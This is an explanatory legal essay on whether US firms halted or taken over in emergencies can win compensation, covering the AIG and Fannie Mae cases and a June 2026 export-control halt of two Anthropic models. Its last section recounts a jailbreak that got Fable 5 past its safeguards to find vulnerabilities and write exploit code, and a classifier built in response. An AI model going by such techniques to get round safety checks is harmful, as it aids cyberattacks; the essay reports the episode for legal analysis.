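# Compensation for firms halted or taken over in an emergency, from the AIG rescue to AI shutdown orders

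## Two kinds of claim against a government that acts in an emergency

When a government takes over a firm or halts its work to prevent a disaster, the firm's owners lose something of value and may demand compensation. In the United States, their chance of getting it depends mostly on what the government did with their property and whether a law allowed it.

The best-known recent example is the rescue of the insurer American International Group (AIG) during the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion, and the government received 79.9% of the company's equity under the loan. Shareholders sued for more than $20 billion, and in 2015 a trial judge agreed that the government had no authority to demand the shares. The Federal Circuit vacated that finding on appeal in *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017), so it is no longer law.

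An artificial intelligence (AI) developer faces the same problem if officials judge one of its systems too dangerous and issue a halt order, a binding order to stop training, running or offering it. The developer keeps its computers and its model but loses the income the model would have earned while the order is in force.

AIG issued shares that the government later sold. A halted developer hands over nothing, and much of the legal difficulty starts there.

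Owners in this position have two main claims for money. In a takings claim, the owner accepts that the government had the power to act and seeks compensation. In an illegal exaction claim, the owner denies that the government had that power and seeks the return of what it got.

### Takings

The last clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, known as the Takings Clause, reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". The Supreme Court explained in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in a passage quoted in Justia's *Just Compensation*, that the clause is meant to stop the government from forcing a few people to carry a burden that in fairness belongs to the public as a whole.

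A taking is government action that appropriates private property, or restricts its use so severely that the Constitution requires payment. Ordinarily, as when it needs land for a road, the government starts formal proceedings and pays for what it condemns. In an emergency, officials are more likely to act at once and leave the owner to sue afterwards, in a suit called inverse condemnation.

Appropriation is the simpler part of the definition. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal scheme that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government to dispose of. The scheme was meant to stabilize the raisin market, which helped the growers, but the Supreme Court still found a taking because the raisins themselves passed to the government. The government must therefore pay for movable goods it takes, just as it must for land. Earlier decisions extend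 the Takings Clause to contract rights, patents and trade secrets, so an AI developer would not lose merely because its model is a file of numbers.

Governments also limit what people may do with property they keep. They do this under the police power, the general power to restrict conduct and property to protect health, safety and welfare. Justia's *When Property is Taken* draws the traditional distinction that a government takes property because the public needs it and regulates property because some use of it would harm the public.

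Two disputes from the Second World War show that compensation can depend on whether the government takes over a business or only orders it to stop. In one, the government seized a laundry's plant for the duration of the war, and the laundry suspended business because it had no other way to serve its customers. The Supreme Court narrowly held that the government had to pay even for the customers the laundry lost. In the other, a federal order shut down a gold mine that officials considered nonessential, so that the miners would work elsewhere. The government never took possession of the mine. The Court found no taking, and the owner got nothing for its lost profits.

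The Constitution's wording gives some support to this distinction. As the Supreme Court observed in 2002, the Takings Clause plainly covers property that the government acquires, but has no comparable reference to rules that forbid an owner from using property in certain ways. For a long time, courts awarded no compensation for such rules. That changed in 1922, when the Court struck down a state law against mining coal beneath people's homes and announced that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking. The Court has never set a formula for how far is too far, and in 1987 it upheld a very similar mining law. A developer ordered to halt would therefore have an uncertain claim, which courts would judge by weighing the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's act.

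An owner who proves a taking receives just compensation, which is normally the property's market value, meaning the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts base the amount on the owner's loss and disregard the government's gain. They also leave out most knock-on losses, unless the market value already reflects them.

### Illegal exactions

The claim for an illegal exaction is older than most lawyers would guess and much less familiar. An illegal exaction is money or property that the government obtained without legal authority and must return. Burbank (2020), in *Illegal Exactions*, finds two features that the cases share: the government acts as a sovereign but beyond its authority, and it enriches itself at someone else's expense. (Renée Burbank had earlier worked on the government's defence in the AIG case.)

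The illegal exaction claim began with taxes. In the 1870s Swift, a match manufacturer, bought revenue stamps from the government to put on its products. A statute promised large buyers a 10% commission, but the tax authorities insisted on paying it in more stamps instead of cash. The Supreme Court held in 1881 that the statute required payment in cash. The government then argued that Swift had accepted the practice without formal protest. The Court rejected this argument in 1884, because the company's only choice had been "to submit to an illegal exaction or discontinue its business".

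For decades afterwards, courts confined the claim to taxes and customs duties. They widened it after the Second World War, when the federal agency that approved sales of American ships to foreign buyers began charging for its approval. The statute let the agency consider defence, foreign policy and commerce, but gave it no power to charge. The court that heard money claims against the government ordered the fees returned, though it awarded no compensation for delays that lasted months. In one of these cases, *Eastport* (1967), the court described the claim as covering money paid to the government "directly or in effect".

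A firm can have a claim for illegal exaction even if the government never received its money. In *Aerolineas Argentinas* (1996), immigration officials had required two foreign airlines to pay for hotels, meals and guards for asylum seekers, years after Congress repealed the law that put such costs on carriers. The airlines had paid hotels and security companies rather than the government. The Federal Circuit still found an exaction, because the government had saved money that it should have spent itself. An unlawful halt order is harder to fit into this pattern, because it costs the developer a great deal without bringing the government money or sparing it an expense.

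The two claims also differ in that a taking requires an authorised act and an exaction requires an unauthorised one, so a court cannot uphold both for the same act. Owners can still plead them as alternatives, as the AIG shareholders did. According to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the trial decision, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, a government must pay for property it seizes lawfully and return property it seizes unlawfully.

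| | Taking | Illegal exaction |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner must show | The government appropriated private property for public use, or restricted it so severely that the Constitution requires payment | The government obtained money or property, directly or in effect, that the law did not allow it to demand |
| Must the act be authorised? | Yes | No; the claim depends on a lack of authority |
| What the owner recovers | Just compensation, normally market value, with an allowance for late payment | The money or property itself, usually without interest; the measure for anything other than money is unsettled |

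The last entry leaves out a complication. If the government wrongly collected money, the remedy is to pay it back. But if it took something else and sold it, a court could order it to give up the proceeds or to compensate the owner for the loss, and these amounts may be very different. Burbank found almost no decisions on which of the two a court should order.

### Why these claims go to a special court

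Both claims must overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. In the early United States, a person with a money claim against the government had to petition Congress or sue the responsible official personally. Congress created a Court of Claims in 1855, at first only to advise it on such petitions, and in 1863 gave the court power to issue final judgments. The Tucker Act of 1887 extended the government's consent to claims founded on the Constitution.

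The government's consent to be sued did not cover torts, which are ordinary civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence, and nineteenth-century judges read that exclusion broadly. If officials seized land and admitted that it belonged to the claimant, the claimant could sue for a taking. If they denied that it was the claimant's, the seizure was a trespass, which is a tort, and no court could order the government to pay. The government could therefore avoid paying by denying the claimant's ownership. The exception for illegal exactions developed against this background.

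The Tucker Act is still the main route. Its present text, in govinfo's *Claims against United States generally*, covers claims founded on the Constitution, a federal statute, a regulation or a contract, and still excludes torts. These claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, one of the two successors to the old Court of Claims, and on appeal to the Federal Circuit. Federal district courts, the ordinary trial courts, can hear them only up to $10,000, and a large firm's claim over an emergency order is likely to exceed that. According to *Takings Claims in the United States Court of Federal Claims*, the Tucker Act is the only grant of jurisdiction for takings claims against the United States above that amount.

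The Tucker Act lets the court hear a claim but creates no right to money, so the claimant must point to some other law that a court can fairly read as requiring payment (a "money-mandating" law). The Takings Clause qualifies because it mentions compensation, but the guarantee of due process, which is the usual constitutional basis for an illegal exaction claim, does not.

Judges disagree about whether plaintiffs alleging an illegal exaction must also find a second, money-mandating law. In a separate opinion in the AIG appeal, Judge Evan Wallach concluded that they must, because otherwise any breach of any statute could become a claim for damages. The Fed Circuit Blog (2021), however, describes a tradition going back to *Eastport* in which a person who had paid money under an illegal demand could recover it whether or not the statute provided for repayment. The majority in the AIG appeal did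 not decide the question. The answer would matter to a halted developer, because an emergency statute may well have no provision about money.

The court is also limited, with few exceptions, to awarding money. It can order the government to reinstate an employee or correct a record alongside a money judgment, and it can issue injunctions in disputes over the award of government contracts. So it could order the government to pay a halted developer, but it could not let the developer switch its model back on.

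### Suing to cancel an order and suing for money

A firm that wants the order lifted generally has to sue in a district court, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The act lets courts set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies, but not award compensation for the harm those decisions caused. It also excludes cases in which another court offers an adequate remedy. The legal scholar Sisk describes how the Federal Circuit has used this exclusion to keep financial disputes in the Court of Federal Claims when claimants disguise them as requests for an injunction.

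The boundary between the two kinds of claim has been disputed since 2025, as universities, states and charities have challenged the Trump administration's cancellation of federal grants. The Supreme Court split that year, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett alone wrote the controlling opinion. The National Law Review reported that her opinion allowed a district court to review the policy guidance behind the cancellations but sent challenges to the cancellations themselves to the Court of Federal Claims. Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026) describes a similar ruling from March 2026, in which an appeals court found a pause in federal funding unlawful but held that the district court could not order the government to pay the withheld money.

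A halt order differs from a cancelled grant. Under a test described in the Sabin Center's *Court of Federal Claims*, some courts consider whether the claimant's right comes from a contract and whether the remedy sought is typical of contract law. A developer that wants to run its own model on its own computers relies on neither a contractual right nor a contractual remedy, so a district court seems the natural place to challenge the order. The grant cases show, however, that winning there may not bring in any money.

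A firm that wants an order cancelled will usually argue that the agency broke the law, but to win compensation for a taking it must treat the agency's act as authorised. Investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008, brought both kinds of claim in different courts. A district court can suspend an order while the case is pending, but a compensation claim can take years. The AIG shareholders sued in 2011 and were still asking the Supreme Court to hear their case in 2018. A young company might not last that long without its main product.

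### What the government owes and what it should pay

All of this concerns the legal question of whether the Constitution or a statute obliges the government to pay, which lawyers answer from texts and precedents. Whether the government should pay is a separate policy question. It depends on who ought to bear the cost of public safety, whether a promise of payment would encourage developers to take more risks, and whether the prospect of a large bill would make officials hesitate when they ought to act.

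What the law requires and what is fair can differ in either direction. A court may find that the government owes nothing to a careful developer that obeyed the law and lost its business anyway, or that it owes a large sum to a firm whose recklessness helped cause the emergency. Neither ruling would settle whether the legal rule behind it is a good one, and a court may be unable to order a payment even if it would be fair.

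Congress can provide compensation when the courts cannot. In 1945 the Supreme Court acknowledged that denying compensation for indirect losses was often harsh, but said that any remedy lay with Congress. It can write compensation into an emergency statute beforehand, or pass a bill afterwards to pay a particular claimant. Either house may refer such a bill to the chief judge of the Court of Federal Claims for a report.

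## The AIG shareholders' case, from the 2008 rescue to its dismissal

AIG's insurance companies were profitable in 2008, but two of its other businesses could need huge amounts of cash at short notice. Its Financial Products division sold credit default swaps, in which the seller collects a premium and pays out if a debt goes bad. Many of the debts depended on home mortgages. When those debts lost value, or when a rating agency downgraded AIG, AIG had to hand its customers cash as security. AIG also lent out securities for cash, and by September 2008 it had put 84% of that cash into risky mortgage investments. The borrowers of the securities could ask for their cash back within days, while the investments had an average life of about five years.

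Judge Thomas Wheeler's trial ruling, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA* (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2015), describes the rescue at length. The appeal court relied on facts that neither side seriously disputed and declined to endorse his other findings, including his account of the more contested events.

### Five days in September 2008

On Friday 12 September, AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, told Timothy Geithner, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), that AIG urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. The estimate rose to $45 billion by Sunday and to at least $75 billion by Monday. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early that Monday, and firms that normally traded with AIG began withholding payments. Bankers from JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs worked through the night to arrange a private loan but failed, mainly because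 AIG seemed to need tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth.

Geithner had told Willumstad in July that the Federal Reserve was unlikely to lend to AIG. The company was not a bank, and officials worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. But by Tuesday 16 September, they had concluded that an AIG bankruptcy would do even more damage than Lehman's. The Federal Reserve Board, the system's governing body in Washington, unanimously approved a loan of up to $85 billion under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency lending in unusual and exigent circumstances.

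According to the Court of Federal Claims, AIG had to pay 12% interest on its rescue loan, plus several fees, while Citibank and Morgan Stanley could borrow at 3.25% to 3.5%. It also had to accept a new chief executive and give up 79.9% of its equity, which the government would keep even after AIG repaid the loan. Officials stopped just short of 80% because a larger stake would probably have required the New York Fed to put all of AIG's assets and debts on its own books.

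Geithner gave Willumstad about two hours to get his board's approval and told him he would no longer be running the company. AIG's twelve directors met at about five o'clock, with three law firms to advise them. Eleven voted to accept. They disliked the terms but thought bankruptcy would be worse, and one director later testified that the loan at least left shareholders with 20% of a company that might recover. Willumstad then signed a signature page with no agreement attached. The Treasury had already found his successor, Edward Liddy, the retired head of the insurer Allstate, after a search of about three hours.

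The government's stake in AIG changed form over the next six days. The Federal Reserve Board had approved warrants, which are options to buy shares later at a set price, but the credit agreement of 22 September promised the government preferred stock that would carry 79.9% of the votes as soon as AIG issued it. The Court of Federal Claims found that this change let the government avoid a shareholder vote and a payment of about $30 billion to exercise the warrants. AIG's directors approved the new terms, but the Federal Reserve Board never voted on them. A trust held the stock for the Treasury's benefit because Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, believed that neither the New York Fed nor the Treasury had authority to own it directly.

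The loan soon proved too small and its terms too harsh. In November 2008 the government cut the interest rate by 5.5 percentage points, extended the loan from two years to five and put in $40 billion of new capital. AIG's share price kept falling, and by early 2009 it sometimes closed below $1. The New York Stock Exchange had warned that after 30 June 2009 it would remove any stock that failed to meet its $1 minimum.

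On that last day AIG's shareholders approved a reverse stock split, which merged every twenty shares into one to raise the price of each. About 3 billion issued shares became about 150 million, but the limit on how many shares AIG could issue stayed at 5 billion. That left more than enough unissued shares for the government to convert its preferred stock into common stock. Shareholders had rejected a separate proposal to raise the limit, and Starr later alleged that the government had used the split to bypass them.

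The government converted its stock in 2011 and had sold all of it by the end of 2012. The Federal Circuit's appeal ruling, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), puts the government's gain at at least $17.6 billion, while Judge Wheeler put it at $22.7 billion. AIG repaid the $85 billion plus about $6.7 billion in interest and fees.

### The trial and the 2015 ruling

Starr International, a private company and one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the United States in November 2011. Its chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. Starr sued for itself and for two classes of shareholders, those who owned AIG stock when the company agreed to the loan and those who owned it at the time of the reverse split. In all, 274,991 shareholders joined.

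The Court of Federal Claims recorded the shareholders' claim as more than $40 billion, about twice the figure in the appeal ruling. Starr's expert valued the government's stake at $35.4 billion, using AIG's share price just after the public learned the full terms of the rescue. The trial took 37 days in the autumn of 2014. The judge heard 36 witnesses, including former Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Geithner.

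Judge Wheeler began with what Section 13(3) allows the Federal Reserve to charge for a loan. The section refers to interest rates but not to shares, and another part of the Act requires those rates to be fixed "with a view of accommodating commerce and business". He concluded that interest was the only charge Congress had authorised.

The government relied on two broader phrases in the Act. Section 13(3) makes loans subject to whatever "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" the Federal Reserve Board may prescribe, and another section gives reserve banks the "incidental powers" they need to carry on the business of banking. Judge Wheeler answered by citing a 1924 Supreme Court decision that authority to do one thing includes whatever is necessary to do it, but does not extend to doing something separate. He considered owning and running a borrower separate from lending to it. He also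 cited an 1897 decision that dealing in company stock was not incidental to the powers of national banks.

A lender can ask for security, and an appeals court had confirmed in 1932 that a reserve bank could take extra collateral. Judge Wheeler thought this decision did not help the government, because a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, but the government kept AIG's shares and sold them at a profit.

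Past practice also favoured the shareholders. Between 1932 and 1936 the Federal Reserve made 123 loans under Section 13(3), to borrowers that included a typewriter company and a vegetable grower. The Court of Federal Claims found that the Federal Reserve had never demanded equity for a Section 13(3) loan before AIG's. This is weaker evidence than the wording of the statute, because AIG's loan was also the largest ever made under that section, and a lender may reasonably ask for more when more of its money is at risk.

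In October 2008 Baxter wrote to Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve Board's general counsel, agreeing that the Federal Reserve had "no power" to hold AIG's shares. Judge Wheeler regarded the trust as a device for getting round this limit. The New York Fed chose the three trustees, all of whom had long-standing ties to the Federal Reserve, and the trust existed solely for the Treasury's benefit.

The government's other main defence was that AIG had agreed to the deal. Judge Wheeler thought it debatable whether the directors had any real choice, but he held that this did not matter, because a company cannot make an unlawful demand lawful by accepting it. He relied on the post-war cases about the agency that charged for approving ship sales. In one of them, the government argued that it could attach any condition it liked because it could have refused permission altogether, and the court rejected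 that argument. Judge Wheeler applied the same reasoning to AIG and held that the Federal Reserve was free to refuse the loan but could not charge a price that Congress had not allowed.

The government responded with a 1901 Supreme Court case. A buyer of public land had paid $2.50 an acre when the statute set the price at $1.25, and the Court held that he could not recover the difference because he had paid voluntarily. Judge Wheeler limited that decision to cases where both sides make the same honest mistake about the amount due. In his view, the officials who took AIG's equity had acted deliberately.

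The judge therefore found an illegal exaction, which disposed of the alternative claim for a taking. He awarded the shareholders nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless. He also rejected the claim over the reverse stock split. Starr had voted for the split, and the evidence suggested its main purpose was to keep AIG listed on the stock exchange.

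### Why the claim belonged to AIG

Both sides appealed. On 9 May 2017 the Federal Circuit held that the wrong party had sued, ending the dispute over the equity without deciding whether the Federal Reserve had broken the law.

A direct claim belongs to a shareholder, who keeps whatever the court awards, while a derivative claim belongs to the company, which receives any money. Under the law of Delaware, where AIG is incorporated, a shareholder can bring a derivative claim only if the directors have wrongly refused to sue or could not decide impartially whether to sue.

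Starr had brought both direct and derivative claims. AIG's board considered Starr's demand that the company sue the government and refused it, so Judge Wheeler dismissed the derivative claims in 2013. Starr did not appeal that decision. By 2017, the shareholders could therefore recover for the lost equity only if they had a direct claim.

Delaware courts decide whether a claim belongs to the company or its shareholders by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. Suppose a company with 100 shares issues 400 new ones to an outsider for too little money. The existing shareholders now own a fifth of the company instead of all of it. Under Delaware law, the company suffered the harm because it sold its stock too cheaply, and the old shares lost value only as a consequence. The company would therefore receive any compensation. The Federal Circuit saw AIG's deal the same way.

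Starr replied that the government might as well have seized four of every five shares each investor owned. The court disagreed because a seizure takes property from a particular shareholder, whereas issuing new stock dilutes everyone's holdings equally. Starr has a point about the economics, since an investor loses about the same amount either way. But the court's rule has the practical advantage that a single board decides whether a lawsuit serves the company as a whole.

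But the rule can also send money to the wrong people. The government had sold its AIG shares by the end of 2012. If AIG had then sued and won, the investors who bought those shares would have gained from the award, while shareholders who had sold their shares after the rescue would have got nothing.

Delaware law at the time made an exception if a controlling shareholder made a company issue it too many shares for too little, and let the other shareholders sue directly. Starr argued that the government had controlled AIG because it was the only lender available and could dictate terms. The Federal Circuit was willing to assume that the government had that much bargaining power, but it did not regard that as control. A party has control if it owes the shareholders a duty of loyalty, as a majority owner or a director does, or if it actually runs the company's affairs.

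The evidence on this point was mixed. By 18 September, four days before the credit agreement, the government had installed Liddy and sent its advisers into AIG's offices. Geithner had told the official leading the monitoring team that she was going to run the company. But Judge Wheeler had found that the directors who approved the deal were independent of the government, and Starr's argument on appeal rested mostly on the one-sided negotiations. The exception would be even less useful to a future plaintiff, because Delaware's Supreme Court abolished it in *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson* (2021).

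Starr also tried to bring a direct claim over the shareholders' lost chance to vote. The court held that Starr had raised this too late, and noted that it had always measured its loss by AIG's share price and never put a value on the vote. The Takings Clause did not give shareholders a claim of their own either. Starr could point to testimony that officials wanted AIG's shareholders to suffer. Paulson agreed that the terms had punished them, but he denied any vindictiveness and said that shareholders are supposed to bear the losses when companies fail. The court answered that shareholders always bear the cost of harsh terms in the end, but that this does not make them the direct target.

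If officials halted an AI developer, its investors would face the same obstacle. The developer could sue over its lost income, but an investor could not sue separately over the fall in the share price. The developer's directors might also have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, especially if they needed its permission to resume work.

### Judge Wallach's opinion and the end of the case

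Judge Wallach agreed that Starr should lose, but for different reasons. He found that Section 13(3) was not money-mandating, so he thought the trial court should have dismissed the illegal exaction claim at the start instead of allowing five years of litigation.

Unlike his two colleagues, he also addressed whether the Federal Reserve had acted lawfully, and concluded that it had. Section 13(3) requires a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction of" the reserve bank. He read this as leaving the form of security to the bank. He noted that lenders commonly take equity, and that a regulation lets national banks accept a share of a borrower's profits, or warrants for its stock, as part of the price of a loan.

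Neither argument quite fits what happened to AIG. Security normally ends when the borrower repays, but the government kept its stake. The regulation that Judge Wallach cited forbids banks to exercise the warrants they receive, but the government obtained most of AIG's votes. His criticism of the evidence about officials' doubts was stronger. Some of the memoranda that Judge Wheeler relied on were drafts by junior staff, and Alvarez had crossed out passages that questioned the Federal Reserve's authority. That criticism does not apply to Baxter's own message.

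Judge Wallach would also have found that Starr lacked standing under the Constitution, because the deal had affected all AIG shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The majority replied that an injury can be personal even when many people share it. It found it odd to say that diluting a stockholder's ownership does not actually injure the stockholder.

On 26 March 2018, the Supreme Court refused to hear Starr's case. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision, but it left Starr with nowhere else to appeal.

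The Federal Circuit's ruling on who may sue and its decision to uphold the rejection of the reverse split claims bind the Court of Federal Claims. Judge Wheeler's finding that the government illegally exacted AIG's equity and his rulings on consent and damages for that claim no longer stand. Lawyers can still cite his reasoning as an argument, but no court has to follow it.

The courts have not settled whether Section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to take equity in 2008. Later laws address the question only indirectly. An act passed soon after the rescue required the Federal Reserve to report any warrants or other potential equity it received for Section 13(3) loans, and amendments in 2010 required reports on other "items of value". Congress evidently expected such deals, but a reporting requirement does not by itself authorize them.

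### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The rule that defeated Starr was an even bigger obstacle for investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), had run both mortgage companies as their conservator since September 2008. The Treasury supplied capital in return for preferred stock and a dividend of 10% a year on what the companies had drawn. For a while the companies had to draw more money from the Treasury to pay the dividend.

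In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a payment of each company's entire net worth above a set reserve, known as the Net Worth Sweep, so private shareholders could no longer expect any dividends. The companies were returning to profit, and for 2013 they paid $130 billion instead of the $19 billion they would have owed under the old formula, according to the court opinion in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* on FindLaw. By the end of 2022 they had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have under the fixed dividend.

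AIG had independent directors who could decide whether to sue, but the FHFA controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it had agreed to the sweep and was unlikely to sue the government over it. The Federal Circuit nevertheless followed its AIG decision in *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022). It treated the shareholders' claims over the sweep as belonging to the companies and stopped one investor from suing on the companies' behalf. In August 2025 it threw out another suit accusing the government of profiting from the two companies at other shareholders' expense, as Corso (2025) reported in *Fed. Circ. Rejects Another Fannie, Freddie Investor Suit*.

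Shareholders had also sued in the federal district court in Washington, where Judge Royce Lamberth dismissed two suits in 2014. He ruled that the amended bailout terms entitled the government to the profits, as described in Fortune's *Court throws out two suits over Fannie Freddie dividends* (2014). In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld most of that decision but sent some of the contract claims back to him. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the sweep was within the FHFA's powers as conservator, so the 2008 statute barred a claim that the agency had exceeded its authority.

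One contract claim survived. A share is partly a contract between the company and the shareholder, and the law reads into such contracts an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Under this covenant, each side promises not to act arbitrarily or unreasonably in a way that deprives the other of what it reasonably expected from the bargain. The shareholders said that the FHFA, as the companies' conservator, had broken that promise by ending any prospect of dividends. Because the promise was made to shareholders, they could sue on their own behalf. Investors in a halted AI developer would have no comparable claim, since officials who order a company to stop do not take over its contracts with its shareholders.

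The first jury to hear the contract claim, in 2022, could not agree on a verdict. In 2023 a second jury found for the shareholders and awarded them $612.4 million, which interest raised to $812 million. The award was a small fraction of the money the Treasury had received, partly because Judge Lamberth did not let the shareholders claim dividends they might have earned. They could claim only for the drop in their shares' value on the day of the announcement, about $1.6 billion.

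The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to set the verdict aside. Judge Lamberth ruled in March 2025 that the shareholders had given the jury ample evidence of continuing harm, according to *Fannie Mae/Freddie Mac*, a page by Kessler Topaz, lawyers for the shareholders. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the judgment on 24 July 2026, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026).

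The FHFA had argued on appeal that the Supreme Court's 2021 decision ruled out the contract claim as well. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the agency could have had the power to impose the sweep and still have broken the shareholders' reasonable expectations by using it. The jury had heard that the sweep was unprecedented and that, two weeks before the announcement, officials received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the dividend they owed.

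The 2008 statute says that no court may "restrain or affect" the agency's work as conservator, but the D.C. Circuit held that this did not prevent an award of damages, because paying the shareholders would not force the agency to cancel the sweep or stop it from imposing another. The court added that anyone who bought newly issued shares now would find it harder to win a similar case, because a second sweep would not surprise them.

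The FHFA also objected that some shareholders had bought their shares after the sweep. The court allowed these later buyers to recover because the claim concerned the dividend rights attached to the shares and so passed to each new owner. One group of investors cross-appealed for the right to seek $48 billion, either as a refund of what they had paid for their shares or as compensation for relying on the original terms. The court rejected both theories and left the judgment at $812 million.

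## The 2026 halt of two AI models, and a bill for a general power

Unlike AIG, Anthropic kept control of its business when the government intervened in June 2026. The Commerce Department restricted who could use two of the company's Claude AI models, and Anthropic then switched them off for everyone.

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer. The company offered Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

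The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred access to the two models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers the same day. Its other models stayed available.

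On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been on the market for three days before the halt, returned the next day after an absence of nearly three weeks.

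Regulators had halted an AI service before. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before the 2026 halt.

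### A disputed jailbreak

The Commerce Department acted because of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used one to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the main public account of the government's position. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Bove, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions no such request.

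The request affects who should bear the loss, because a company that declined a chance to fix a flaw quietly has a weaker case for compensation than one that first learned of the flaw when it received the order.

Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described a much smaller danger, saying the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new model releases.

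Anthropic's 30 June account added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But in Anthropic's own tests of other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Outsiders had little to check these results against, because the government published no evidence when it acted.

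Anthropic and the government then worked together on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government can argue that the halt produced a repair within three weeks, and Anthropic can reply that its customers now face more refusals to guard against something that rival models do anyway.

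Some observers suspected another motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court ruled in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

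According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. This strengthens the fairness argument for compensating Anthropic, because its competitors could keep selling comparable models while Anthropic alone bore the cost of the precaution. It does not show that the June order was a pretext, since Amazon's finding was real and the controls ended once Anthropic had dealt with it.

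### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. These rules let the department tell a company by private letter that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Officials had already used such "is informed" letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* treats the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

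On paper, the letter required a licence to serve foreigners and left Anthropic free to serve Americans. The government could argue that the order did not cause the loss of American customers, and that Anthropic lost them because it could not tell them apart from foreign users. This argument would be weaker if officials knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting both models down.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited in it. One covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter applied to foreigners from all countries, and Commerce did not explain in it what military-intelligence use the models served. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

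Neither provision establishes that a foreigner who types a question into a model has received an export. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the servers.

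Commerce's past positions make its theory harder to defend. It explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover it.

Commerce has two possible replies. The first is to point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed export rule.

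The other reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This avoids the difficulty about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. However, Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the two models as a whole and identified no class of answers. The order fits the law best as applied to the few foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and a court might have upheld that part alone.

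Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible on its face, while the essay calls it novel and uncertain. Its validity would determine whether Anthropic could claim for a taking or only for an illegal exaction.

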